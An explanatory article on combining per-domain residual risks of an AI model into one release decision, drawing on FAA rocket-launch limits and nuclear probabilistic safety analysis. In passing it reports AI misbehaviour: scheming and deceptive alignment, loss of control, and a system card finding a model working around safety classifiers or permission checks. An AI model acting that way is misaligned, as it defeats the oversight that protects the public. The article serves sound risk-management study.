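# Combining residual risks from separate hazards into one decision to deploy an AI model

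## Why one AI model gets several risk judgments and only one deployment decision

Risk aggregation means combining several risks into one judgment about their total. It matters to companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, because they study each type of risk separately. Specialists in biology test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Security researchers test whether it could break into computer networks, and others look for signs that it might act against the wishes of the people running it. Each group reaches its own conclusion, but the company makes one decision about whether to release the model.

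### The basic terms

A hazard domain is a class of harm that a developer assesses separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has three, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Microsoft drew up the list in its own *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) with advice from internal and external experts. Another common domain is loss of control, in which a model pursues goals its operators did not choose and evades correction.

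Risk, in safety engineering, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the part that remains after safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a training method reported by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The method reportedly cut the risk of scheming (a model covertly working towards its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. A developer who releases the model accepts the remaining risk. Residual risk can also include risk that nobody has identified, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), which is identical to the international standard ISO 31073. That portion is part of the total even though no domain team has a record of it.

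A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Two sketches of safety cases for AI each make one claim about total risk and support it hazard by hazard. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set an objective that rules out any system with a chance of 1 in 10 million a year or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To show that a model meets it, their argument goes through a list of dangerous capabilities and claims that the model falls short of each one. Feakins and colleagues support the claim that their system does not lead to catastrophe with two branches of argument, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for deceptive alignment, meaning a model that only pretends to behave well.

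A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds first among the elements they share. For example, the AI company Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Because a threshold describes what a model can do, rather than the probability or amount of harm, a model can cross it and still carry little residual risk if its safeguards work.

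Suppose an AI model has four hazard domains, and its developer measures risk as the chance of a catastrophe within a year. The per-domain limit is the most residual risk the developer accepts from any one domain, such as 5 in 10,000 a year. The overall tolerance is the most it accepts from all hazards together, for a stated system and period, such as 10 in 10,000 a year. Aggregation combines the four separate estimates into one quantity that the developer can compare with the overall tolerance. These figures are illustrative, not recommended limits.

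### Separate experts, evidence and safeguards

Developers have good reasons to assess risks by domain, as one release illustrates. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) draws on panels of specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and then scored that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Interpreting such results takes someone who can judge why the experts disagree, even within one domain.

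The cyber evidence consists of benchmark suites and attempts to break the safeguards. For misalignment, which covers models acting on their own aims, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitored its use inside the company. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A virologist would have little basis for judging that figure, and there is no obvious way to compare it with a median score of 2 out of 4.

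Safeguards differ between hazards as much as the evidence does. Anthropic guards against weapons misuse with classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who gets exemptions from them, a bug bounty, and security against theft of the model. Classifiers that screen users' requests are much less effective against a model that misbehaves on a harmless task. A developer can also set the level of protection separately for each domain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, describes biological safeguards carried over from the Fable models and a cyber policy carried over from Claude Opus 5.

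The conclusions take different forms. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be low but not negligible. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had reduced its confidence, and it kept the risk from automated AI research at low. For cyber, the card's executive summary describes the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards but does not grade the risk. The summary does not give a combined judgment of these risks, although Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports intended as an overall assessment across its models.

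### Release accepts every risk at once

The abilities that worry biologists and those that worry security researchers sit in the same set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so a developer cannot release the part that passed in biology and hold back the part still under discussion in cybersecurity. Buhl and colleagues expect such a model to be deployed widely in many cases, with many users free to put it to open-ended use.

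Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, comes closest to an exception. Fable is open to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos, which relaxes some of those safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The arrangement separates users and the protections that apply to them, but each release still means accepting several risks together. Releasing Fable to the public means accepting the biological and cyber risks that get past the classifiers, along with the risk of misalignment. Releasing Mythos to a vetted laboratory means accepting a different mixture, with looser safeguards and a smaller, known group of users. A developer who offers both has to count both against the overall risk tolerance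 for the period.

Other forms of release also do not let the developer accept one domain's risk and decline the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and access to a model that the developer hosts. These options replace a yes-or-no decision with a choice among several packages of risks, and they can greatly reduce some of those risks.

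### No agreed criteria for the total

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and collected the problems that remain unsolved for frontier AI. One is how to decide whether a model's overall risk is acceptable. They found that developers' safety frameworks tend to cover decisions about individual risks, and that the step of combining those risks and the criteria for judging the result are often absent or implicit. They don't count how many frameworks include such criteria.

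Part of the difficulty is that a developer cannot add up risks across domains without stating an amount of risk for each one, and capability thresholds do not state such amounts. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these thresholds with United States aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' frameworks and identifies a similar problem. One framework scored 4% on setting a risk tolerance because each capability threshold served as an implicit tolerance and phrases such as "severe harm" were not defined further. The paper proposes a stated maximum risk for every domain, ideally in terms of probability and severity. These limits would provide the numbers needed for an overall judgment, but the developer would still have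 to decide how to combine them.

Risk managers outside AI have methods for combining risks into a total. Ziosi and colleagues mention weighted sums, methods that allow for links between risks, and the "globally at least equivalent" principle, under which an adverse risk may be acceptable if equal or greater reductions elsewhere make up for it. Few researchers have examined whether these methods work for frontier AI. Combining these risks is difficult because they may depend on one another, a combined figure loses information, the same model serves very different applications, and some risks are much easier to quantify than others. The harms also differ in kind, and include money lost to a cyberattack, deaths from a weapon, and damage to public trust or people's rights. Ziosi and colleagues class the problem as a challenge to established risk management, so developers could not solve it just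 by following existing standards more faithfully.

Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, which anyone setting a rule for the total has to decide. Suppose the invented model has a residual risk of 7 in 10,000 in one domain and 0.5 in 10,000 in each of the other three. If the estimates can be added, the total is 8.5 in 10,000, which is within the overall tolerance of 10 in 10,000 even though one domain is over its limit of 5 in 10,000.

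The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a category defined by use in sensitive areas, appear in the European Commission's *Article 9*. They require providers to bring both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk to an acceptable level. These rules cover a different class of product, but a developer who followed the same pattern would hold the invented model back. The principle of global equivalence favors deploying it, since the low risks in three domains could offset the high risk in the fourth. How convincing that is depends on why the developer set a limit for each domain. If the limit only served to keep the total down, the breach hardly matters, because the total is acceptable. If the developer set it because nobody should have to bear more risk than that from, say, an engineered pathogen, then very low risk in cyber doesn't compensate for the breach.

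### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about whether a model is "safe enough to release" comes from running three questions together:

- Does each domain pass? The developer compares every residual risk with its per-domain limit. For the invented model that means four comparisons with 5 in 10,000.
- Does the total pass? The developer combines the four residual risks and compares the result with 10 in 10,000.
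- Do the benefits justify the total? A model can stay within its overall tolerance and still be of so little use that even a small risk is not worth taking.

Under the standard ISO 14971, medical-device makers also have to judge both individual risks and their total. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, an explanation by the British standards body BSI, describes how. The maker first controls each risk and judges it acceptable, in some cases because benefits outweigh it. The maker then evaluates the total, because several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly big one. The criteria for the total may differ from those for single risks. If the total risk is unacceptable, the maker can add controls, change the device or restrict its intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of that works, development has to stop.

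The standard's second edition had makers test the total residual risk against acceptability criteria first and consider benefits only if the total failed. This left it unclear which criteria applied and whether benefits could already count in the first test. The third edition replaced the two steps with one evaluation of the total in relation to the benefits. So the people with the most practice at combining risks judge single risks separately from the total, and weigh the total and the benefits together.

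There is a case for at least documenting an AI model's benefits separately from its risks. The ISO vocabulary defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear residual risk in order to achieve one's objectives, so whoever sets an overall tolerance has probably allowed for some benefits already. A developer who then uses the same benefits to justify a total risk above the tolerance counts them twice. Weighing benefits against risks is also unreliable. Some developers' frameworks do it, but Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, where many of the harms are hard to quantify.

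A developer can weigh a model's benefits against its total risk only after working out that total. The first question is therefore how to combine the residual risks from separate hazard domains and compare the result with an overall tolerance. The second is when a model that passes in every domain should still fail as a whole.

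## How every separate limit can be met while the total is too high

Suppose the teams assessing the invented model estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe in each of its four domains as follows.

| Hazard domain | Residual risk (in 10,000 a year) | Limit (in 10,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 4 | 5 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 5 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 2 | 5 |
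| Sum | 13 | 10 (overall tolerance) |

The risk in each of the four domains is within its limit, but the sum of the risks is above the tolerance. The teams may have made no errors, and a reviewer who checked the four assessments one at a time would find nothing to object to.

### Adding the probabilities

The chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their chances, minus the chance that both happen:

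P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term corrects for the years with both events, which the sum counts twice. Since a probability is never negative, P(A or B) cannot be more than P(A) + P(B). The same step covers a third event, if one treats "A or B" as a single event and adds C to it, and so on for any number. The result is the union bound:

P(at least one of A₁, …, Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)

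The bound holds however the hazards are related. For the invented model, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore at most 13 in 10,000. The bound does not prove that the chance is above 10 in 10,000. If catastrophes in different domains tended to happen in the same years, the chance of at least one would be lower than the sum, though never lower than 4 in 10,000, the largest single estimate.

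The exact figure is easy to work out if the hazards are independent, meaning that a catastrophe in one domain makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of a year without any catastrophe is then the product of the four separate chances of avoiding one:

0.9996 × 0.9996 × 0.9997 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.9987006

That leaves a chance of about 12.994 in 10,000 that at least one happens, so the simple sum is too high by only 0.006 in 10,000. The error is tiny because two rare events seldom happen in the same year. Events in two independent domains, each with an annual chance of 4 in 10,000, would coincide about 16 times in 100 million years. The error is much larger when the probabilities are large. If four independent events each have a 40% chance, their probabilities sum to 160%, but the chance of at least one is 87%.

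### When separate limits protect the total

Meeting every separate limit guarantees an acceptable total if the limits sum to no more than the overall tolerance. By the union bound, the chance of any catastrophe is at most the sum of the residual risks, which is at most the sum of the limits when each risk is within its limit. The invented developer's limits do not meet this condition, because four limits of 5 add up to 20, twice the tolerance. A limit of 2.5 in each domain would meet it, but the model in the table would then exceed the limit in three of the four domains.

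If the limit per domain is fixed, the permitted total grows with the number of domains. Adding a fifth domain with a limit of 5 would bring the sum of the limits to 25. This does not make the model more dangerous, and a hazard with a limit is better controlled than one without. But a developer who wants to keep the total under 10 has to either lower the existing limits whenever a domain is added or check the total directly.

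A set of risks can also break one limit while the total is acceptable, as in the earlier estimates that totaled 8.5. A developer who looked only at the separate limits would hold back a model with those risks and release the one with a total of 13.

Lowering every limit to 2.5 would stop the release with a total risk of 13, but it would also block more models whose totals are acceptable, such as one with a risk of 3 in one domain and 1 in each of the others. The developer can avoid some of these rejections by dividing the tolerance unevenly among the domains, if it knows in advance which ones will need the highest limits.

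### Splitting a hazard into smaller ones

Whether a model passes also depends on how its developer divides risk into domains. Suppose another model has a cyber risk of 8 in 10,000, which is over the limit of 5. Its developer splits the domain into attacks on power grids and attacks on banks, with a risk of 4 in each, and applies the usual limit to each. Both domains now pass, although the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is still 8 in 10,000. A risk of any size could pass this way if the developer divided it into enough domains.

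This can happen without bad faith, because specialists tend to divide a subject more finely as they learn more about it, and there is no single correct list of domains. OpenAI's framework treats biological and chemical capabilities as one domain. A developer that assessed biology and chemistry separately, with the same limit for each, would permit twice as much risk from the two together. The developer can prevent this by dividing the limit whenever it divides the hazard, so that power grids and banks get 2.5 each. Checking the total also works, because 4 and 4 still add up to 8.

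### Three limits for one rocket launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American commercial rocket launches, has used both approaches. It limits the danger to the public from three hazards: falling debris, toxic releases, and the blast wave from an explosion, which can shatter windows far from the launch pad. Until 2016 each hazard had its own limit.

The FAA measures the danger in expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would seriously injure or kill over many repetitions. Analysts multiply the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would hurt, then add these up. A 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person counts the same as a 1 in a million chance of hurting a hundred. The old limit for each hazard was 0.00003 expected casualties, or about one casualty per 33,000 launches. Unlike probabilities, expected casualties add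 exactly even when the hazards are connected, as long as analysts don't count the same injured person twice.

The FAA took its first limit, 30 in a million, from the US Air Force in 1999 and applied it only to debris. As the agency recounts in the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, it then proposed the same limit for all three hazards combined. Commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA called an assessment of the total risk "an ideal approach" and considered a higher limit on the total, but it had no historical data to justify one. In 2006 it gave each hazard a separate limit of 30, which allowed a total of 90 in a million, three times the total it had first proposed.

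By 2014 the FAA wanted to replace the separate limits, and it explained why with two imaginary rockets. The first has expected casualties of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. Its total is 90 in a million, and the rules allow it to launch. The second has 31 in a million from debris and none from the other two hazards, and the rules forbid it to launch. The FAA reasoned that the number of people a launch might seriously injure matters more than which hazard injures them.

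The same difficulty had arisen with a real launch a year earlier, when SpaceX wanted to fly a new version of its Falcon 9 rocket from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. According to the FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013), layers of warm air are common there and can reflect a shock wave back towards the ground, where it breaks more glass. The Air Force also put the new rocket's chance of failure at nearly 50% on each of its first two flights. The chance of daytime weather in September that would meet the blast limit was virtually zero. But the risks from debris and toxic release were very low, and the combined risk would be under 100 in a million about 40% of the time. The FAA waived the blast limit on condition that the total stayed at or below 100 in a million, and kept the limits of 30 in a million for debris and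 toxic release. The satellite launch went ahead and harmed no member of the public.

### The single limit of 2016

The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 expected casualties for debris, toxic release and blast combined. The agency relied heavily on the experience of the Air Force and NASA. The Air Force had conducted over 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 in a million before moving in 2010 to 100 in a million for the three hazards combined. NASA made a similar change that year, after about 129 launches. The FAA had also needed to grant waivers for every commercial mission to the International Space Station up to 2014, and it expected operators to need 38 more over the following ten years if the rule didn't change.

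The launch record is long, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if each of 5,000 launches had carried the full risk of 100 in a million, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.5 in total, so a record with no casualties would be unsurprising under either limit. ACTA, a company that had built a tool for calculating the uncertainty in such risk estimates, objected that a few successful missions under waivers were statistically irrelevant. The FAA replied that it was not relying on those missions. The law lets it regulate launches only as far as public safety requires, and the Air Force and NASA had found no justification in the data for a total limit below 100. The main support for the new limit is therefore the judgment of two experienced agencies. When the rocket company Blue Origin asked for a limit ten times higher, the FAA refused, partly because too few launches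 with a risk above 100 in a million had taken place without casualties.

The FAA also had to answer two of its own earlier doubts about adding the hazards. The first was that debris, fumes and blast injure people in different ways. By 2014 its answer was that all three estimates use the same measure, injuries of level 3 ("serious") or above on the six-level scale that emergency medical staff use. The second doubt was that pessimistic assumptions about different hazards can conflict. A cautious blast analyst assumes that everyone is indoors, near glass, while a cautious toxic-release analyst assumes that some people are outside, so adding their results counts some of the same people as both indoors and outdoors.

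The Federal Register proposal recommends realistic assumptions over pessimistic ones, but argues that the error from adding pessimistic estimates is small anyway because conditions that raise one risk usually lower another. In a 2012 SpaceX launch, for example, debris accounted for 98 to 121 in a million, toxic release for less than 10, and blast for almost nothing. This argument is convincing when one hazard dominates. If all three contributed similar amounts, adding pessimistic estimates could overstate the total considerably.

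### What rounding does to the limit

The FAA states the new limit to one significant figure, as 1 × 10⁻⁴. Analysts add the estimates for the three hazards and round the sum to one significant figure too. In the FAA's example, a launch with 90 in a million from debris, 9 in a million from toxic release and 50 in a million from blast has a total of 149 in a million, which rounds to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and meets the limit. A total of 151 in a million would round to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and exceed it.

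The FAA justified the rounding by the uncertainty of the estimates, especially of the chance that the rocket fails. Even for the Delta II, which had failed 9 times in 227 launches, valid methods put the chance of failure on one later mission anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. The chance is harder to estimate for rockets with few flights. For a rocket whose first two flights succeeded, a standard method gives a failure probability of 28%, with about a one in five chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

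ACTA called the difference between 100 and 149 in a million "real and significant", and pointed out that rounding raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. It suggested, among other options, a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have allowed totals up to 95 in a million after rounding. The FAA answered that this implied more precision than the estimates have. But 9 in 100,000 also has one significant figure, and the FAA's own cut-off separates 149 from 151. Uncertainty is a good reason not to report a second digit, but it doesn't by itself justify giving the launch the benefit of the doubt, because a regulator could equally require a safety margin below the limit.

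The same convention would reverse the result for the invented AI model. Its total of 13 in 10,000 rounds to 10 in 10,000 to one significant figure, so it would meet the tolerance, as would any total below 15 in 10,000. A developer therefore has to choose a rounding rule before seeing the estimates and treat that rule as part of the tolerance.

Even without rounding, the new launch limit of 100 was looser than the three old limits of 30 combined, which allowed at most 90. A launch that met all three old limits therefore could not exceed the new total on these hazards. The reform corrected the opposite failure, in which one hazard grounded a rocket whose total risk was acceptable. It is good evidence that separate limits can rank risks in the wrong order, and that a regulator can work with a total once the hazards share a scale.

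### Separate budgets for launch and reentry

The FAA combined the hazards but gave launch and reentry separate limits. Its old rule for spacecraft that return to Earth limited the combined debris risk of launch and reentry to 30 in a million. The FAA had earlier refused to give each phase its own limit of 30 because that would have permitted a total of 60. When SpaceX applied to fly the first commercial reentry from orbit, the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Mission Risk Restriction for Reentry and a Reentry Vehicle* (2010) lifted the combined limit for that mission. The total risk was 47 in a million, with launch and reentry each under 30. The 2016 rule gave each phase its own limit of 1 in 10,000, so a complete mission may now carry a risk of 2 in 10,000 before rounding.

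The FAA's separate risk budgets for launch and reentry resemble separate budgets for cyberattacks on power grids and on banks, but the FAA had a better reason for the split. Once the spacecraft is in orbit, the operator checks its condition and then decides whether to bring it down. By then, the operator can do nothing about the risk the launch posed. Launch and reentry also tend to endanger different people, and different companies may carry them out. ACTA accepted the separation where the operator checks the spacecraft before deciding on reentry, but noted that neither budget covers a spacecraft that fails its check and later falls out of orbit uncontrolled. The FAA agreed that it does not regulate this risk, because the law covers only deliberate reentries.

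Suborbital flights, which go up and come straight back down, kept a single limit for the whole trip because gravity brings the vehicle down without a separate decision to return. The FAA made an exception in 2024 for test flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. According to the waiver in the Federal Register (2024), the single limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to these flights because they stopped just short of orbit. SpaceX asked for a limit of 1 in 10,000 until the upper stage first shuts down its engines and another 1 in 10,000 from then until landing. The FAA agreed, which doubled the permitted total.

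The FAA considered the flight path more like an orbital mission than a suborbital one, but safer than an actual orbital mission with a return. A Starship that failed in orbit could come down almost anywhere, with a risk 40 to 50 times the limit, while debris from the test flights would fall in the Indian Ocean. This is a strong reason to prefer that path to an orbital one, but a weaker reason to have two budgets, because Starship descends after its engines shut down whether or not anyone approves the reentry.

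Releasing an AI model is closer to a suborbital flight, because one decision exposes the public to the risks of every domain. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it later, but each decision about whether to do so still involves the risks of all the domains together.

### Risk to one person and the current rules

Expected casualties measure the danger to the public as a whole, and they can be low even when someone who lives near the launch site faces a high risk. The FAA therefore also limits the probability that a launch injures any particular person. The 2016 rule kept this limit at 1 in a million per hazard for rockets that fly only once, while the limit for reusable rockets and returning spacecraft was 1 in a million for all hazards combined over the whole mission. ACTA called this inconsistent. The FAA answered that a change was outside the scope of the rule and that it lacked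 the data to justify one.

The limits for single-use rockets allowed the total risk to be too high even when each hazard met its own limit. The collective limits had ruled this out. Suppose someone near the launch site faced a risk of 0.8 in a million from each of three hazards. Each hazard would meet its limit, but that person's total risk would be 2.4 in a million, more than twice what the FAA accepted for a mission with a reusable rocket.

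The FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and reentry licensing now takes place under the current rules, Part 450. The online edition of the regulation, eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), sets two limits on the combined risk from debris, toxic release and blast. The total for the public must not exceed 0.0001 expected casualties, and the risk to any one person must not exceed 1 in a million. The neighbour's risk of 2.4 in a million would now stop the launch. Reentry has its own pair of limits with the same values. For spacecraft that return, these separate limits loosened the individual limit, which had previously covered the whole mission.

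Part 450 sets separate limits for aircraft, for workers at neighbouring sites and for important facilities and satellites, as well as a limit on the total. Operators must also guard against accidents that are very unlikely but could hurt many people. They can do this by using a system that aborts the flight, by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened, or by demonstrating enough reliability. The total covers only three named hazards, and the eCFR text leaves any other danger to the public to a case-by-case decision.

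The 2016 limit left out people on ships, but Part 450 includes them. In its *Recommendation Report* (2026), the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group from industry and government that the FAA convened, complains that the agency added this risk without raising the limits. Some launches that the FAA approved under the older rules may now exceed the limits or need extra precautions. The committee wants the FAA to raise the limits or go back to its earlier way of protecting ships. Its industry members would benefit from either change, but the committee is right that adding a hazard under a fixed total makes the rule stricter. Giving the new hazard its own separate limit would instead raise the amount of risk that the rules permit.

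A limit on the total risk of each launch does not limit the total risk of many launches. Two hundred launches a year at 1 in 10,000 would produce 0.02 expected casualties a year, or one every 50 years, and twice as many launches would double the expected casualties. A presentation by the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended combining the 1 in 10,000 limit with a yearly target of one third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground. The FAA presented the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee with the idea of a yearly risk budget for the whole launch industry, with a limit for each mission that depends on what the rocket can carry. Some members were interested, but the committee did not reach unanimous agreement on any approach. If an AI developer released several models a year and applied its risk tolerance to each one separately, its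 total risk would also grow with the number of releases.

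## How nuclear safety checks accidents one by one and then adds them up

Launch regulators add up the risks from three hazards, while a safety analysis of a nuclear power station can add up the risks from thousands of possible accidents. Nuclear engineers also test the design against a short list of severe accidents, each on its own. The nuclear industry therefore judges both the separate hazards and the total, as an AI developer needs to do.

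Nuclear engineers check accidents one by one using deterministic safety analysis, a pass-or-fail test of whether a plant survives a chosen accident under pessimistic assumptions. To assess the total risk, they use probabilistic safety analysis (called probabilistic risk assessment in the United States), which estimates how often accidents of all modelled kinds would happen and how bad they would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares how five industries use the two methods and argues that AI needs both.

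### Testing a reactor against a burst pipe

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. Water carries the heat away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The fuel may then overheat and release radioactive material.

The analysis begins with a list of initiating events, which are failures or disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of the outside electricity supply. Engineers select the design-basis accidents from this list, a limited set of severe but credible accidents that the plant must withstand. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual approach as picking worst cases that bound the rest, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest object that might crash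 into the reactor building.

Finding the worst case takes work even for pipes. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* covers breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system, with water escaping from both ends. It requires operators to calculate breaks of different sizes and locations until they are confident they have included the most severe.

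Engineers then add pessimistic conditions. They may assume that the reactor starts in its worst operating state, that the operators respond late and that more equipment fails. For a loss-of-coolant accident, they assume that the single worst failure of a safety system happens at the same time as the break. If that failure is the loss of an emergency pump, the remaining equipment has to protect the core.

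Engineers then compare the calculated outcome with fixed criteria. The American rule has five:

- The cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction of cladding with water or steam produces at most 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
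- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- The core stays at an acceptably low temperature for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

Other deterministic analyses apply limits on radiation dose. Whatever the criteria, the result is pass or fail and doesn't depend on how often pipes break.

Some of these criteria are substitutes for the outcome that matters. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) traces the temperature and oxidation limits to a more basic aim, keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. The American industry now wants to use more highly enriched fuel and leave it in the reactor longer. A central question is whether such fuel would break up and scatter in a loss-of-coolant accident, so engineers can't assume the old limits will work as well for the new fuel.

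The method also allows some use of probability. Operators may replace the prescribed calculation with a realistic one if they estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability of meeting the criteria. This probability concerns the accuracy of the calculation, not the chance of an accident. An operator that later finds an error that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

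Deciding which accidents belong in the design basis takes some judgment, and American regulators are still defining the category. In July, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules. The proposal would add "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event" to the general definitions for reactor licensing, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It would also require NRC staff to publish guidance on how to categorise events using data, as the law firm Balch & Bingham explains in *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026).

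### From one power cut to the total

Probabilistic analysis also starts from initiating events, but it tries to cover every credible accident and uses realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out the steps, and an invented plant can illustrate them.

Suppose the plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years on average, a frequency of 0.05 a year. Its pumps then depend on emergency generators. Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with the power cut and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. If the generators start, the core is safe. They fail in 1 power cut in 100, and the core is then damaged unless outside power returns in time. It returns too late in 1 of every 50 such cases. The chance that a power cut leads to core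 damage is therefore 1/100 × 1/50, or 2 in 10,000.

The figure of 1 in 100 for the generators comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The plant has two generators, and either one is enough. Each fails to start 1 time in 20 from causes that don't affect the other, so both fail this way 1 time in 400. A maintenance mistake repeated on both generators stops them another 3 times in 400. The total is about 4 in 400, or 1 in 100, and most of it comes from the shared mistake.

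Analysts repeat this for the other initiating events. They multiply each event's frequency by the chance that it leads to core damage, and add the results:

| Initiating event | Frequency (a year) | Chance of core damage | Core damage (in a million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.05 | 2 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Large pipe break | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Unplanned shutdown | 1 | 5 in a million | 5 |
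| Total | | | 16 |

The same sum in symbols, with f for the frequency of each initiating event and p for the chance that it ends in core damage, is:

f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ = 0.00001 + 0.000001 + 0.000005 = 0.000016

The total is 1.6 accidents per 100,000 years of operation, or one in about 62,500 years. Frequencies are averages, so they add exactly, as expected casualties do.

The burst pipe takes up much of the deterministic analysis but contributes only a sixteenth of this total. The largest contribution comes from a more ordinary disturbance that happens 50 times as often. The ranking could be different at a real plant, but engineers would not discover it by testing each accident separately.

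*Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, a page on the educational website What is Nuclear, gives the American benchmark for core damage as 1 in 10,000 a year. The invented total is about a sixth of that. The NRC derived the benchmark from broader public health goals, so that designers could show that they approximately met those goals without calculating the harm to the public. Some nuclear rules limit individual accident sequences as well as their total.

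### Core damage, release and harm

Level 1 ends with the frequency of core damage. Core damage may hurt nobody outside the plant, so a full analysis continues for two more levels. In Level 2, analysts examine whether the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, would hold in each sequence that damages the core. They consider, for example, whether tubes in the steam generator rupture and whether water can still cool the core debris. They then estimate the frequency and size of radioactive releases. In Level 3, they estimate the effects on people and land, which depend on the wind, the rain, how many people are nearby and how quickly they leave.

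The accident that matters most can change from one level to the next. Suppose that core damage after a pipe break leads to a release half the time, but core damage after either of the other two events does so only 2% of the time. The pipe break then contributes 0.5 releases in a million years, the power cut 0.2 and the shutdown 0.1. The pipe break contributed a sixteenth of the core damage but now accounts for five eighths of the releases. The total of 0.8 in a million per year is well below the American benchmark for large early releases, which What is Nuclear gives as 1 in 100,000 per year.

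An AI developer who estimates risk only up to an intermediate event, such as a model giving a dangerous answer, has done something like a Level 1 analysis. If dangerous answers lead to harm much more often in one domain than another, counting those answers will rank the domains wrongly.

The total also depends on what analysts include. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* defines the scope of an assessment by five factors, including the sources of radiation, the operating states of the plant and the kinds of initiating event. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that risk assessments covered damage to the reactor core but left out the pools of used fuel, which are also a serious danger to health. A total that omits the pools can be too low for the site even if it is correct for the reactor. Fires and earthquakes add further accident sequences,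 often with less reliable estimates.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first to use this approach systematically. It combined event trees and fault trees to estimate the likelihood and consequences of complex accidents, according to Touzet and colleagues. Four years later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

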